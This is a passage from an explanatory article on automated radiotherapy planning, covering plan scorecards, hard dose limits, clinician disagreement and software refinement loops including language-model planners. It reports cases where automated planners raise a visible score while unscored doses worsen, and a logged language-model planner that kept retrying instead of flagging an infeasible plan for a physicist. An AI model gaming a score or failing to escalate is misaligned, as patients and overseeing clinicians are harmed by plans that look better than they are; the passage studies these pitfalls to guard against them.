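| Lungs, without the visible tumour | V20; V5; mean dose |
| Spinal cord | Dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³ |
| Heart | Dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³; mean dose |
| Left anterior descending artery, which supplies the heart muscle | Share receiving 15 Gy |
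| Oesophagus | Dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³; mean dose |
| Brachial plexus (the nerves to the arm), great vessels and trachea | Dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³ of each |

Several items overlap on purpose. In the example plan, 96% of the PTV received 60 Gy and 98% received 57 Gy. These two figures don't show whether the last 2% falls slightly or far short of 57 Gy, which the 54 Gy and 99.5% items help to determine.

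Overlap between items also changes their effective weights. V20, V5 and mean lung dose tend to rise and fall together, so a plan that lowers one usually gains points on all three. To see how much the lungs count toward the score, an oncologist has to add up the points for all three. The paper lists the 18 items without their point values, so a hospital would have to get those values before it could judge the trade-offs.

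Gao and colleagues do print the code for the rules. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines and gives any value beyond the last point the same score as that point. If the rule for the spinal cord ends with zero points at 50 Gy, a cord dose of 70 Gy also gets zero. This is a sensible way to keep scores within bounds, but it can make a dangerous plan hard to spot.

### Keeping hard limits out of the sum

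The following example is invented, with only three measures and a maximum of 50 points. Two plans for the same lung patient score as follows:

| Measure | Rule | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTV receiving 60 Gy | 0 points at 90%, 20 at 95%, 25 at 98% | 95%: 20.0 points | 98%: 25.0 points |
| Spinal cord maximum | 10 points at 35 Gy, falling to 0 at 50 Gy | 45 Gy: 3.3 points | 52 Gy: 0 points |
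| Lung V20 | 15 points at 15%, falling to 0 at 35% | 20%: 11.3 points | 15%: 15.0 points |
| **Total** | | **34.6 points** | **40.0 points** |

Plan A's spinal cord scores 10 × (50 − 45) / (50 − 35) = 3.3. Plan B scores more than 5 points higher overall, although it gives the cord more than 50 Gy and too much dose there can paralyse the patient. B's better target coverage and lower lung dose outweigh the overdose in the total. If B gave the cord 60 Gy, it would still score 40.

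A planner would notice this and reject plan B, but software that only maximises the total score would choose it. The same flaw can also affect a system during training, because developers now use scorecards there too. *Any2Any 3D Diffusion Models with Knowledge Transfer* (2026) describes a dose-generating model that gets its training reward from head and neck and lung scorecards.

Giving the cord more weight does not solve the problem. Plan A would overtake B if the cord were worth more than about 26 points, which is more than the target is worth. But if A's cord dose were 49.9 Gy, just inside the limit, it would earn almost no points, and A would beat B only if the cord were worth more than 1,300 points. At that weight, lowering the cord dose by a single gray would add 87 points, more than twice what the target and lungs can contribute together. The software would then give up tumour coverage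 to reduce a cord dose that was already safe.

The better solution is to test the limit first and score only the plans that pass. *Fully automated searching for the optimal VMAT jaw settings* does this for hot spots by removing every plan with a dose above 107% of the prescription before ranking the rest. In the invented example, plan B would be excluded at 50 Gy. The cord could keep its 10 points, which would then only reward lower doses among acceptable plans.

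Other ways of combining the measures have the same weakness. The LLaMA-based system takes a geometric mean of dose measures after comparing each with its protocol limit. If the cord dose is 4% over its limit, a reduction of about 4% in another measure cancels it out. *An Uncertainty-Guided Digital Twin Framework for Online Adaptive Proton Therapy* (2026) uses rules that each reach zero points at a value beyond which the plan would not be delivered, but it then simply adds the points, so someone still has to check whether any rule scored zero.

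*OpenGray* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that plan radiotherapy, shows how much the choice can matter. Its score is

S = 0.5H + 0.3(1 − V) + 0.2R

where H is the fraction of hard goals met, V is the average violation of the soft goals and R measures organ sparing against a reference. Missing most hard goals lowers H but does not reject the plan. With ten hard goals, one miss costs 0.05, which a plan can recover by lowering V by about 0.17. Giving the hard goals more weight hardly changed the ranking of the competing systems, with rank correlations of 0.857 to 0.970 against the original order, where 1 means no change. Tightening the threshold for outright rejection changed it more, with correlations of 0.515 to 0.786.

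Researchers can also report violations separately from the score. In *Beam geometry optimization and convergence mode evaluation for knowledge‐based planning*, Lam, Luca and colleagues (2026) made 480 whole-brain plans for 20 patients and scored them out of 184. They separately counted six plans that exceeded the 17 Gy limit for the hippocampi, which an average score alone would have concealed. All six came from the optimiser's least thorough setting on one of the two machines.

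A scorecard can't make every goal a hard limit, because many patients would then have no acceptable plan. Gintz and colleagues note that users of their software seldom set hard constraints for this reason. *ALMo* (2026), a planning system for cervical cancer, separates an aim from a limit for each organ, and its grading scheme counts only a broken limit as a major deficiency. If no plan meets every limit, the software should stop and return the case to the oncologist, as a planner would. An oncologist may have good reasons to accept 52 Gy to part of the spinal cord, but a scorecard should not let points earned on other goals offset that dose.

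### What a scorecard cannot detect

A plan can pass every hard limit, score well and still be wrong. The most serious gap in the lung scorecard is that every item depends on the outlines being correct. If someone enters a 3 mm margin where the protocol requires 5 mm, the score will probably rise, because the PTV is smaller and easier to cover and less healthy lung lies inside the high-dose region.

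Bad organ outlines can do the same. Gao and colleagues use AI to outline organs and report that it sometimes returns an empty or extremely small structure. If the AI outlined only the top centimetre of the oesophagus, far from the beams, the plan could get full marks for sparing it. If the outline were missing, there would be nothing to score. Gintz and colleagues left unoutlined organs out of the total, which is fair when comparing two plans for one patient but gives no warning that an outline is missing.

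The DVH does not record where the dose falls, so two plans with correct outlines can have the same lung V20 even if one irradiates the healthiest part of the lung and the other a part that the tumour has already blocked. A scorecard can include some questions about position, but each covers only what its writer thought to ask. For example, the Moffitt scorecard gives 10 points if the hottest point lies in the visible tumour, 5 if it lies elsewhere in the high-dose PTV, 1 if it lies in the lower-dose PTV, and none otherwise.

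Tissue that nobody outlined has no measures. The lung scorecard has no item for the skin, ribs, liver or stomach, so a plan can put a hot spot in the chest wall without losing points. The software's starting goals discourage this by setting a limit of 63 Gy in a ring of surrounding tissue, but the ring is not among the 18 scored items. An item for the highest dose anywhere in the body, like the one in the Moffitt scorecard, would penalize some of these hot spots.

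The score doesn't account for earlier radiotherapy unless someone has added the old dose to the new. Plan A gives the spinal cord 45 Gy. If the same stretch of cord had received 30 Gy three years before, the total would be 75 Gy, before any allowance for healing, but plan A would still score 34.6. The score also leaves out the patient's own priorities. Gao and colleagues use one standard scorecard per treatment site and list the lack of patient-specific detail as a limitation. They suggest writing several scorecards with dosimetrists, which would capture differences between departments more easily than the needs of one person with diseased lungs.

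The score is also based on the calculated dose, which the machine may not deliver accurately. Lam and colleagues raised the average score of one type of plan from 114 to 142 by letting the optimiser run longer. The amount of radiation the machine had to produce rose by 13%, a possible sign that the plans had become harder to deliver. The researchers therefore measured the delivery of the five plans with the highest output on each of two machines, and all ten met the department's criteria. The scoring index in *Comprehensive dosimetric and clinical evaluation of lexicographic optimization-based planning for cervical cancer* includes delivery accuracy and plan complexity alongside coverage and organ sparing.

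Patients also move, and no treatment reproduces the planning scan exactly. Proton therapy is especially sensitive to such errors. *Towards consensus on practical probabilistic evaluation metrics for clinical decision making* (2026) simulated 10,000 courses of treatment for each of 60 proton plans from three Dutch centres and calibrated target goals at a 90% probability level. A scorecard could use these goals instead of the ordinary ones, but someone would have to decide whether a 10% risk of missing the goal is acceptable.

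### Comparing the score with clinicians' choices

*Limiting treatment plan complexity by applying a novel commercial tool* describes the Plan Quality Metric as mimicking the judgement of a clinical team. A hospital can test this by showing clinicians pairs of plans without the scores and counting how often they choose the better-scoring plan. Gao and colleagues did not run this test, and they decline to call their plans better than clinical ones based on scores or DVHs alone.

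Ventura, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment*, tested a score called SPIDERplan against clinicians' judgment. The score divides each organ's dose by its tolerance dose, does the reverse for the targets, and takes a weighted sum, so lower is better. Three oncologists from three Portuguese hospitals each reviewed two plans for each of 20 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer. They worked independently and could see the dose distribution, the DVHs and the dose statistics, but not the scores. To check each oncologist's consistency, the researchers showed four of the pairs a second time with the positions of the plans swapped.

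SPIDERplan's score matched 45 of the oncologists' 60 choices (75%), compared with about half expected by chance. The three oncologists agreed on the better plan for only 10 of the 20 patients. For each of the other 10, a ranking could match at most two of the three choices, so the highest possible total was around 50, and SPIDERplan did well by that standard.

Most of the mismatches involved plans with nearly equal scores. Ventura and colleagues therefore proposed treating score differences below 0.005 as ties, which raised agreement to 55 of 60. This figure is too high because they chose the threshold after seeing the results for the same 20 patients, and because a tie counts as agreement whichever plan the oncologist preferred. A hospital would have to test the threshold on new patients before relying on it.

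Ventura and colleagues also used an algorithm to find the weights that best reproduced the oncologists' majority preference, with two ways of grouping the organs. The learned weights matched 46 and 44 of the 60 choices, about the same as the 45 matched by one oncologist's own weights. With one of the groupings, the algorithm gave the lowest weight to the critical organs, which include the brainstem and spinal cord. Ventura and colleagues point out that all the plans spared these organs well and differed little in this respect, so the choice rarely depended on them. A scorecard learned from good plans can therefore undervalue the organs whose overdose would be most dangerous, which is another reason to protect them with hard limits.

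The oncologists stuck to their first choice in only six of the 12 hidden repeats. The researchers had drawn these pairs from the most similar plans, so some changes of mind were to be expected. The oncologists were far more consistent when they graded each plan as good, admissible with minor deviations or not admissible.

Such a test could be improved by having clinicians compare plans in stages. In *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface* (2026), four oncologists compared plans for cervical cancer first on the dose-volume figures, then after scrolling through the dose on each slice, and finally overall. If an oncologist prefers a different plan after seeing the slices, they must have shown something that the figures left out. The test of *ALMo* is less useful for judging automation because a clinician picked the best of three plans for each patient and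 graded only that one, so the grades depend partly on a human choice.

A safety test also needs bad plans. Ventura's oncologists graded more than two thirds of the plans as good and only 8% as not admissible. A hospital can learn little from agreement on such a sample about how the score would rate a plan that no oncologist would accept.

### How far clinicians disagree with one another

The three Portuguese oncologists may have disagreed because they came from different hospitals with different protocols. *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (Cagni, Botti and colleagues, 2021) avoided these differences by studying one department in Reggio Emilia, Italy. All five oncologists and all four physicists who worked there on head and neck cancer scored the same 65 plans, giving 585 scores. The plans were for 15 patients with cancer of the oropharynx,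 the part of the throat behind the mouth.

Each patient had the plan actually used for treatment, an automated plan built to the department's agreed priorities and one or three further automated plans with those priorities deliberately altered. The observers saw all of a patient's plans together without knowing their origin. They scored each from 1 to 7, where 1 and 2 meant unacceptable, 3 to 5 meant acceptable if further planning could not improve it, and 6 and 7 meant ready to deliver. Cagni and colleagues then compared every possible pair of observers:

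| What the two observers had to agree on | Median agreement | Agreement if they scored at random |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 27.7% | 14.3% |
| One of the three categories | 58.5% | 33.3% |
| Acceptable or unacceptable | 78.5% | 50% |

For at least 15 of the 65 plans, one observer would have delivered the plan immediately while another called it unacceptable. Oncologists agreed with each other no better than they agreed with physicists.

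The 78.5% agreement is only about 10 percentage points above chance. The random figure of 50% assumes that observers reject half of all plans, but the typical observer rejected 18.8%. Two people who each rejected that share at random would agree on about 69% of plans, because both would accept most of them. Observers also agreed more often about the standard automated plans (93.3%) than about the treated ones (80.0%). Much of that difference has the same explanation, since they typically rejected 4.4% of the automated plans and 14.8% of the treated ones.

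One oncologist and one physicist scored everything again at least a month later. The oncologist gave the same score 40% of the time and the physicist 52%. On the simpler question of whether a plan was acceptable, the oncologist reversed 9 of 65 verdicts and the physicist 2. A scorecard would give the same answer both times, but that answer could still be wrong.

Some features of the study probably exaggerated the disagreement. The observers had no clinical information about the patients, and a plan that would have passed on its own may look unacceptable beside a better one. This could be why they rejected some plans that clinicians had already used to treat patients. Head and neck plans are also among the harder ones to judge because they involve several dose levels and many nearby organs.

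All 65 plans respected the department's hard limits for the brainstem, spinal cord and similar structures, so the observers were disagreeing about trade-offs, which a scorecard handles with points. There is no settled clinical ranking of these trade-offs for a scorecard to match. Cagni and colleagues suggest that departments discuss their requirements until they share a precise view of plan quality. A department could then write down that view as a scorecard. The nine observers were not shown a plan that overdosed the spinal cord, so we don't know from this study whether they would have agreed to reject one.

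## Running the refinement loop without a planner

Once a hospital has a scorecard and hard limits, software can take over the planner's cycle of optimising a plan, reading the dose and resetting the goals. Gao and colleagues built such a system, AIRTP (Automated Iterative RT Planning), around the 18-item lung scorecard. They also published the rules that replace the planner's judgement about what to change next, so anyone can trace how the software changes a plan. AIRTP runs as a script inside Eclipse, Varian's commercial planning system, and nobody adjusts the plan while it runs.

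### From the scan to a first plan

AIRTP starts with a CT scan and takes the prescription and the clinic's target outlines as given. Siemens contouring software then outlines the organs at risk.

Next, the script builds helper structures, which have no anatomical meaning but let the optimiser control the dose in a particular place. One kind is the part of an organ outside the PTV. Where the oesophagus runs through the target, it has to receive the full dose, so a goal for the whole organ would conflict with the goal for the target. Setting a goal for only the part outside the PTV avoids most of that conflict. Another kind is a ring of tissue around the target. In head and neck plans, the ring around the highest-dose PTV runs from 2 mm to 30 mm outside it, and a dose goal there makes the dose fall off quickly.

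The script sets up the beams from templates. For a lung tumour, it measures the sideways distance from the isocentre, the point around which the gantry rotates, to the middle of the body. If the distance is more than 5 cm, it uses a template for the left or right lung. Otherwise it uses the full range of angles. A VMAT plan gets two arcs and an IMRT plan gets seven or nine fixed beams. The lung patient from the first section would probably get the right-lung template, but the diseased lymph nodes could shift the isocentre to within 5 cm of the midline, and the script would then use the full range of angles.

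For head and neck cancer, RapidPlan supplies the first set of goals. For lung cancer, the script uses a fixed list of 15, of which these matter most:

| Structure | Initial goal | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PTV | At least 60 Gy and at most 63 Gy everywhere | 300 |
| Ring of surrounding tissue | At most 63 Gy | 250 |
| Lungs, without the visible tumour | V20 below 18.5%, V5 below 32.5%, mean below 5 Gy | 100 |
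| Spinal cord | At most 22 Gy | 80 |
| Heart | At most 55 Gy, mean below 5 Gy | 60 |
| Oesophagus | Mean below 15 Gy | 60 |

The organ goals are much stricter than clinical limits. The lung plan in the first section had a V20 of 27% and a V5 of 52%, so it would miss both goals by a wide margin. As in manual tuning, a strict goal keeps the optimiser working on an organ. The goal has to be lower than the dose the planner wants, and planners learn how much lower only from experience. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this one of the "hidden rules" of Eclipse.

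### One round of the loop

After the first optimisation, the script rebuilds the list of goals in each round. It sets the goals for the target and its rings from the prescription, with the same priorities as before. It reads each organ's DVH at seven volumes (1%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and sets a goal slightly below the dose at each. It then adds goals based on the scorecard items. Eclipse optimises the plan against the new list, and the next round starts from the result.

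Suppose that the hottest 30% of the oesophagus outside the PTV receives at least 30 Gy. For this kind of helper structure, when the dose d is above 20 Gy, the published code sets

new goal = the larger of 0.95d and d − 3

and gives it a priority of 120. Here 0.95 × 30 is 28.5 and 30 − 3 is 27, so the new goal is 28.5 Gy. Above 60 Gy the second term is the larger, which means that the goal is never more than 3 Gy below the current dose. The rule for whole organs is similar but caps the step at 2 Gy, or at 1 Gy where the dose is already above 63 Gy.

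Goals from the scorecard take bigger steps. The code uses the larger of 0.85d and d − 7, so a mean oesophagus dose of 30 Gy leads to a goal of 25.5 Gy. The priority depends on how the item is scoring:

priority = 60 + 20 × min(|m|, 7) / (1 + e^(s/3))

where s is the item's current score and m is the slope of its scoring rule in points per gray. An item gets a high priority if it scores badly and a small improvement would earn many points.

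This formula has a weakness when an organ is badly overdosed. The invented spinal cord rule from the previous section gives 10 points at 35 Gy and falls to 0 at 50 Gy. A cord dose of 50 Gy leads to a goal of 43 Gy with a priority of about 67, and so does a dose of 60 Gy, because the rule ends at 50 Gy. The optimiser's own penalty still grows with the miss, but the loop does not raise the priority. Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by giving large negative scores to missed criteria, which can push the priority of a steeply scored item towards 200. That is still below the lung target's 300, so a scorecard priority alone does not act as a hard limit.

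### Why the steps are small

A simplified calculation shows why the goals move only a little at a time. Suppose an organ receives 30 Gy, the target is fully covered, and every gray taken from the organ costs the target one gray. If the optimiser takes x grays from both, with a goal of g for the organ and AIRTP's priorities of 120 and 300, the sum of squared penalties is

F = 120(30 − x − g)² + 300x²

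This is smallest when x = (2/7)(30 − g). With a goal of 28.5 Gy, the target loses 0.43 Gy. If the software jumped straight to a goal of 15 Gy, the target would lose 4.3 Gy, or about 7% of a 60 Gy prescription. Small steps therefore limit the harm when the optimiser cannot meet a goal.

AIRTP also calculates each new goal from the dose the plan achieved, not from the previous goal. In the simplified example, the rounds go like this:

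| Round | Organ goal | Organ dose achieved | Target shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.50 Gy | 29.57 Gy | 0.43 Gy |
| 2 | 28.09 Gy | 29.46 Gy | 0.54 Gy |
| 3 | 27.98 Gy | 29.42 Gy | 0.58 Gy |
| After many rounds | 27.94 Gy | 29.41 Gy | 0.59 Gy |

If the software instead lowered the goal by 5% every round regardless of the result, the goal would be below 18 Gy after ten rounds and the dose to the target would have fallen by more than 3 Gy.

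Real plans have more room for improvement than this example. In the first rounds, the loop can often lower the dose to an organ without worsening the dose to the target, as a planner can by tightening a goal that the plan already meets. Once that room is used up, further rounds improve the dose to one structure by worsening it for another, and the loop's settings determine how much worse it gets.

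### What convergence guarantees

The loop has converged when another round no longer changes the score appreciably. Gao and colleagues report that plans tend to converge to a high score if the parameters are reasonable, but this is an observation about their plans, not a mathematical guarantee. The published algorithm runs for a maximum number of rounds and outputs a series of plans. It has no definition of convergence and no step for returning to an earlier plan if a later one is worse, so a hospital would have to add both.

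Even clear convergence shows only that the goals, margins and priorities have reached a balance. In the simplified example, the organ dose settles at 29.41 Gy because the margin is 5%. With a 10% margin, it would settle at 28.85 Gy and the target shortfall would almost double, to 1.15 Gy. The loop converges as clearly in both cases, so an oncologist can't use convergence to judge which result is better for the patient.

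*OpenGray* directly tests whether more computation fixes a bad plan. Its tasks include 25 difficult but achievable requests, each with a stored plan that meets every hard goal. All four planning systems submitted a plan every time, but 24% of their plans missed a hard goal that the stored plan had met. In some, the near-minimum dose to the main target was up to 9.7 Gy too low, even after the allowed tolerance. The researchers then let the rule-based system run up to 5,000 iterations per optimisation instead of 500. The optimisations converged, but the same six plans missed the same goals, and the near-minimum target dose changed by less than 0.02 Gy. The same optimiser had produced the stored plans within the original iteration limit, so the failures came from the goals that the rule-based system had set for the optimiser.

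### What AIRTP achieved

Gao and colleagues say an automatic plan takes 0.3 to 1 hour, compared with 3 to 6 hours by hand. Planners in Beijing needed a median of only about an hour for a lung VMAT plan, so some departments would save less time. Gao's group released more than 4,000 plans for more than 1,500 patients with lung or head and neck cancer, for use in a 2025 dose-prediction competition.

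Refinement raised the scores in all the head and neck groups compared with the first plans produced from RapidPlan's goals, which nobody had tuned. This shows that the loop improves on its starting point, but it is little evidence of how the loop compares with a good planner. The paper makes that comparison for two randomly chosen head and neck cases. In one, the automatic plan gave the target a more even dose without giving the organs more. Gao and colleagues saw no significant drop in quality compared with clinical plans, but they do not claim an improvement.

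Gao and colleagues built AIRTP to make training data, and used the scorecard to remove or re-plan what they call corner cases. That makes sense for a dataset, but a hospital can't remove a patient whose anatomy the software can't handle. The released plans are the ones left after this selection, so they can't be used to estimate how often the loop fails. In their printed examples, Gao and colleagues also drop structures that are very small or that overlap heavily with the target. These structures then have no effect on the score, even though an organ that overlaps heavily with the target is likely to receive a very high dose.

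### Other ways to choose the next goals

Cardenas and Harms disagree about whether to remove planners, but they were on the same winning team in a planning competition. *Knowledge-based planning, multicriteria optimization, and plan scorecards* (Cardenas, Cardan and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's entry to the competition, which was held at ESTRO's 2023 physics workshop. The organisers supplied CT scans of 16 prostate cancer patients in three phases, and the software had to draw the outlines and make the plans with minimal human input. The team combined RapidPlan with scorecards and multicriteria optimisation, which explores the trade-offs between goals instead of fixing one set of weights at the start.

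The entry won all three phases with 79.9, 77.3 and 78.5 points out of 100, leading second place by 0.4 to 6.4 points. When the organisers later supplied the outlines, the team's score rose to 90.0. Outlining mistakes probably account for much of the difference, although the team also had more time to improve its software. Because the team had written its scorecards from the competition's scoring criteria, a high score shows that the software is good at reaching the goals it was given. Cardenas and colleagues leave clinical acceptability to future studies.

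AIRTP resets goals by fixed rules, but software can also learn such rules by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program trains on many past patients' cases, changing goals or priorities and receiving a reward when the plan improves. Yang and colleagues at Duke University list several such planners from their own group, including one for head and neck IMRT in 2024. They note that the method can need a lot of computation and that experts must define the reward.

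*Large-scale automatic carbon ion treatment planning for head and neck cancers* (2025) shows how this can work with many goals at once. It assigns a separate learning agent to each optimisation parameter for the CTV and 18 organs. In each round, every agent receives the current DVHs and adjusts its parameter by a small step within limits that people set. The agents' reward comes from a plan score, so a flaw in the score is harder to correct than in AIRTP. If an oncologist finds a bad trade-off in AIRTP's scorecard, the next plan can use a corrected scorecard, but a reinforcement-learning planner has already learned the trade-off and would have to be retrained.

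Large language models do not need to be trained on past plans. The software gives the model the current doses, the clinical goals and the results of earlier rounds as text, and the model writes the next set of goals. Yang and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse in this way and published its reasoning for one patient. The model took large steps at first and smaller ones later, much like a planner. To bring the maximum dose to the jaw below 70 Gy, it lowered the goal to as little as 58 Gy. The dose stayed at around 70 Gy while the penalty rose, so the model relaxed the goal to protect the target.

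Several groups have built planners of this kind. *A feasibility study of automating radiotherapy planning with large language model agents* (Wang and Liu, 2025) presents GPT-Plan, in which models act as a dosimetrist and a physicist. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a planner for brain metastases. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) reviews work by Wei and colleagues on cervical cancer.

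Among the 2026 successors, Jafar, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, use a neural network to choose the planning settings and a language model to interpret a physician's spoken corrections. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) puts a model that predicts the dose into an automatic planning pipeline. Their tests were small:

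| Planner | Patients or plans tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Plan (Wang and Liu) | 12 lung, 5 cervical | Better target coverage than another automatic method in lung; comparable with a senior physicist in cervical cancer |
| Wei and colleagues' planner | 35 cervical | Average of 9.8 or 16.3 minutes per plan, depending on the model |
| GPT-4.1 in Eclipse (Yang and colleagues) | 20 head and neck | Maximum dose 106.5% of the prescription, against 108.8% in clinical plans; under 5 minutes |
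| SAGE (Nusrat and colleagues) | 41 with brain metastases | Median target coverage 96.8%, against 96.5% in clinical plans |
| Whole-brain planner (Jafar and colleagues) | 15 | 14 plans acceptable; about 7 minutes, against 15 by hand |
| Pipeline in *Learning the Dose Manifold* | 30 | Median of 15.2 minutes; no automatic plan needed re-planning, against four delivered plans |

The times suggest the loop is no longer the slow part of planning. The quality results are harder to compare because each group chose its own measures, and planning a whole-brain treatment with two opposing beams is far easier than planning for the throat.

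These systems also differ in where a person stays involved. In the SAGE study, a medical physicist reviewed every plan and sent back those that needed work. In Jafar and colleagues' system, the physician asks for a change aloud and the software translates the request into a fixed target, such as raising a near-minimum dose by at least 5%. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which a reinforcement-learning program makes the first plan and a language model revises it on the physician's instructions. Without a planner, the physician in the last two designs has to notice faults as well as judge trade-offs.

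### When the score rises and the plan gets worse

A planner who keeps tightening goals will usually stop when the dose starts to look odd, but an automated loop continues until it meets a stopping rule. Until then, it can raise the score by worsening anything the score leaves out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The physics of radiotherapy also makes this likely, because an X-ray beam deposits dose all along its path through the body. Dose that the optimiser keeps out of a scored organ often ends up in unscored tissue, such as the chest wall.

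Refinement can also worsen items that carry little weight in the scorecard. In one of Gao and colleagues' head and neck examples, planned with nine fixed beams, refinement raised the score from 95.84 to 109.70. About 10 of those 14 points came from lower doses to the lips, the mouth and the back of the neck, and from less excess dose in the low-dose target. The maximum dose to the spinal cord region rose from 45.4 to 46.9 Gy, but this lowered the score by only 0.56 points. In a VMAT example, the score rose from 117.92 to 127.23, although the dose to the hottest part of the oesophagus rose from 48.5 to 53.6 Gy, which lowered the score by 0.13 points. An oncologist might accept both trade-offs, but would not see them in the total score.

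Yang and colleagues show how misleading a short list of measures can be. They ran GPT-4.1 with and without hints about how the optimiser works. The plans made without hints were slightly better on two measures, with a lower maximum dose (74.2 Gy against 74.5 Gy) and less spill of the prescribed dose around the main target. But their maximum dose to the spinal cord with a 5 mm margin averaged 48.9 Gy, against 44.5 Gy with hints, and their median dose to the pharynx averaged 49.2 Gy, against 39.9 Gy with hints. The model wasn't optimising a score in this experiment, but a loop that scored only the target would have chosen the worse plans.

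SAGE had the same difficulty with a measure missing from its first instructions. The researchers told it to cover the target while respecting the organ limits, and it stopped when the plan met all the listed goals. In some plans the high-dose region did not follow the target's shape closely enough, so the physicist returned them with a standard request to improve the fit. The second versions were significantly better. The loop could therefore fix the fault once someone pointed it out, but its stopping rule had let it finish without doing so.

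Software can also produce plans that are hard to deliver. None of the 540 plans submitted in *OpenGray* met the limit on beam complexity that the reference plans respected, because nobody had imposed it on the optimiser. A real machine might therefore fail to deliver the calculated doses, even if the planning systems were well designed.

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*. They had several methods choose the weights of 12 planning goals for 60 head and neck patients, each with ten predicted dose distributions to imitate. The methods tried to reduce the average amount by which a plan broke ten clinical criteria. The researchers also kept two scores hidden until each method had chosen its plan. One of them compared the plan's DVH values with an expert's reference plan. The table gives the improvement over plans with equal weights,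 in gray:

| Method | Full optimisations allowed | Visible score | Hidden DVH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian search | 3 | +0.155 | +0.247 |
| The same search, free to choose when to run a full optimisation | 3 | +0.236 | +0.070 |
| SAAS-BO, a Bayesian search for many variables | 3 | +0.228 | −0.075 |
| SAAS-BO | 16 | +0.649 | +0.660 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model | 3 | +0.613 | +0.599 |

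In the first three rows, the methods that did better on the visible score did worse on the hidden one. SAAS-BO's hidden score was slightly worse than that of equal weights, although a difference that small could be chance. With only three full optimisations, these methods depended mostly on a quick estimate of the visible score, which contained no information about the rest of the plan. When SAAS-BO could run 16 full optimisations, both scores rose, so the two aims did not conflict.

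The language model did well on both scores with only three. It may have started from more sensible weights. Detailed dose feedback doesn't explain the result, because the model did almost as well when Miao and colleagues showed it only the single visible score. The danger remains, since a language model given only dose figures receives no more information about unscored tissue than AIRTP does. Wang and Liu tried giving their models dose images as well, but the models interpreted the images inaccurately.

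### Spotting the problem and stopping in time

The *RadOncGym* result suggests keeping some measures out of the loop as a safeguard and watching them as the score rises. For the lung patient, these could include the highest dose outside the PTV, the mean dose to the liver, the volume of the body receiving 30 Gy, and the amount of radiation the machine must produce. If the score gains 3 points over five rounds while the chest wall dose climbs, the loop has probably run out of real improvements.

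If the software uses a measure to decide when to stop or which plan to keep, that measure is no longer an independent check on the plans. A hospital would therefore need one set of measures for the software and another that only an auditor sees. It would also have to change the auditor's set occasionally, because developers who know which measures an audit uses will tend to improve scores on those.

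Comparing the first and last plans item by item helps to find trades like the extra 5 Gy to the oesophagus. A widening gap between a goal and the dose achieved is another sign of drift, as when the jaw dose stayed at 70 Gy while the goal fell to 58 Gy. AIRTP's rule keeps this gap small, so a better sign there would be an organ whose dose has stopped falling while target coverage continues to get worse. These comparisons need a record of intermediate plans. A hospital that uses a planner as fast as the one in *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* may not have any, and would have to look for drift across many patients instead.

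A hospital could set the number of rounds by having clinicians compare plans from, say, the third and tenth rounds without knowing which was which. If they preferred the earlier plan or saw no difference, the later rounds would only add risk. The software should then stop after a few rounds with little gain and return the best plan that passed every hard limit, which may not be the last one. Jafar and colleagues use a limited version of this rule, in which the software returns to the previous plan if it finds no settings that satisfy the physician's request.

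The loop also needs a way to stop when it is failing, because some requests are impossible and more rounds cannot help. *OpenGray* includes ten such requests, in which the target overlaps the jaw. Suppose the two share 100 small blocks of tissue, and each block must either underdose the target or overdose the jaw. If the goals tolerate 30 underdosed blocks in the target and 50 overdosed blocks in the jaw, at least 20 blocks will exceed those limits whatever the optimiser does. A planner built entirely on a large commercial language model flagged this kind of conflict for review in only 25% of attempts, even though it had all the necessary numbers. A few lines of arithmetic caught nine of the ten, so a hospital should do this check in conventional code before the loop starts.

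Refinement software must be able to act on a failure as well as recognise it. *OpenGray* also examined the logs of 39 SAGE runs from July to September 2026. In 35 of them, the plan met every goal, usually after a single dose calculation. In the other four, one goal failed at all ten attempts. The language model named the failing goals correctly in every reply, but its instructions gave it no option to stop and call for a person. For one patient, the instructions did include a rule to flag the plan as infeasible if the maximum target dose still failed after four attempts. The model never raised the flag, because its input included only the three most recent attempts and not the attempt number. A counter outside the language model would have stopped the run after the fourth attempt and sent the case to a physicist.

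## Finding what can go wrong and building automatic checks

If a hospital removes the planner, either software or the later reviewers have to take over the planner's checks. An automatic check finds only the kinds of error it was written to find, so the hospital first needs a list of what can go wrong. Physicists at MD Anderson drew up such a list for the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), their tool for clinics with few specialists.

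### How the RPA makes a plan

The RPA needs two approvals before it starts. The oncologist approves a plan order, which includes the treatment site, the prescription, and answers to questions about pregnancy, pacemakers, implants and earlier radiotherapy. Clinic staff separately approve the CT scan. In the version MD Anderson described in 2018, planning for cervical cancer needed no further input and took an average of 21 minutes. For head and neck cancer, the software paused so that the oncologist could draw the visible tumour and correct the other outlines.

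The cervical plan used four fixed beams, from the front, the back and each side. The software located the isocentre from three markers on the patient's body, outlined the body and the pelvic bones, and shaped each beam around landmarks on those bones. It then calculated the dose and adjusted the relative strength of the beams to make the dose even. The physician reviewed the plan as a document before the clinic received the files for its own checks. A plan like this is much simpler than a VMAT plan, so it avoids the risks of a refinement loop and of automatic tumour outlines.

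### Scoring each failure

Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering method for finding weak points before they cause harm. A team divides a process into steps, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure to deal with the worst first. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the RPA's cervical workflow, from the scan to the physician's approval. It divided the workflow into 30 steps and found 68 failure modes with 113 causes.

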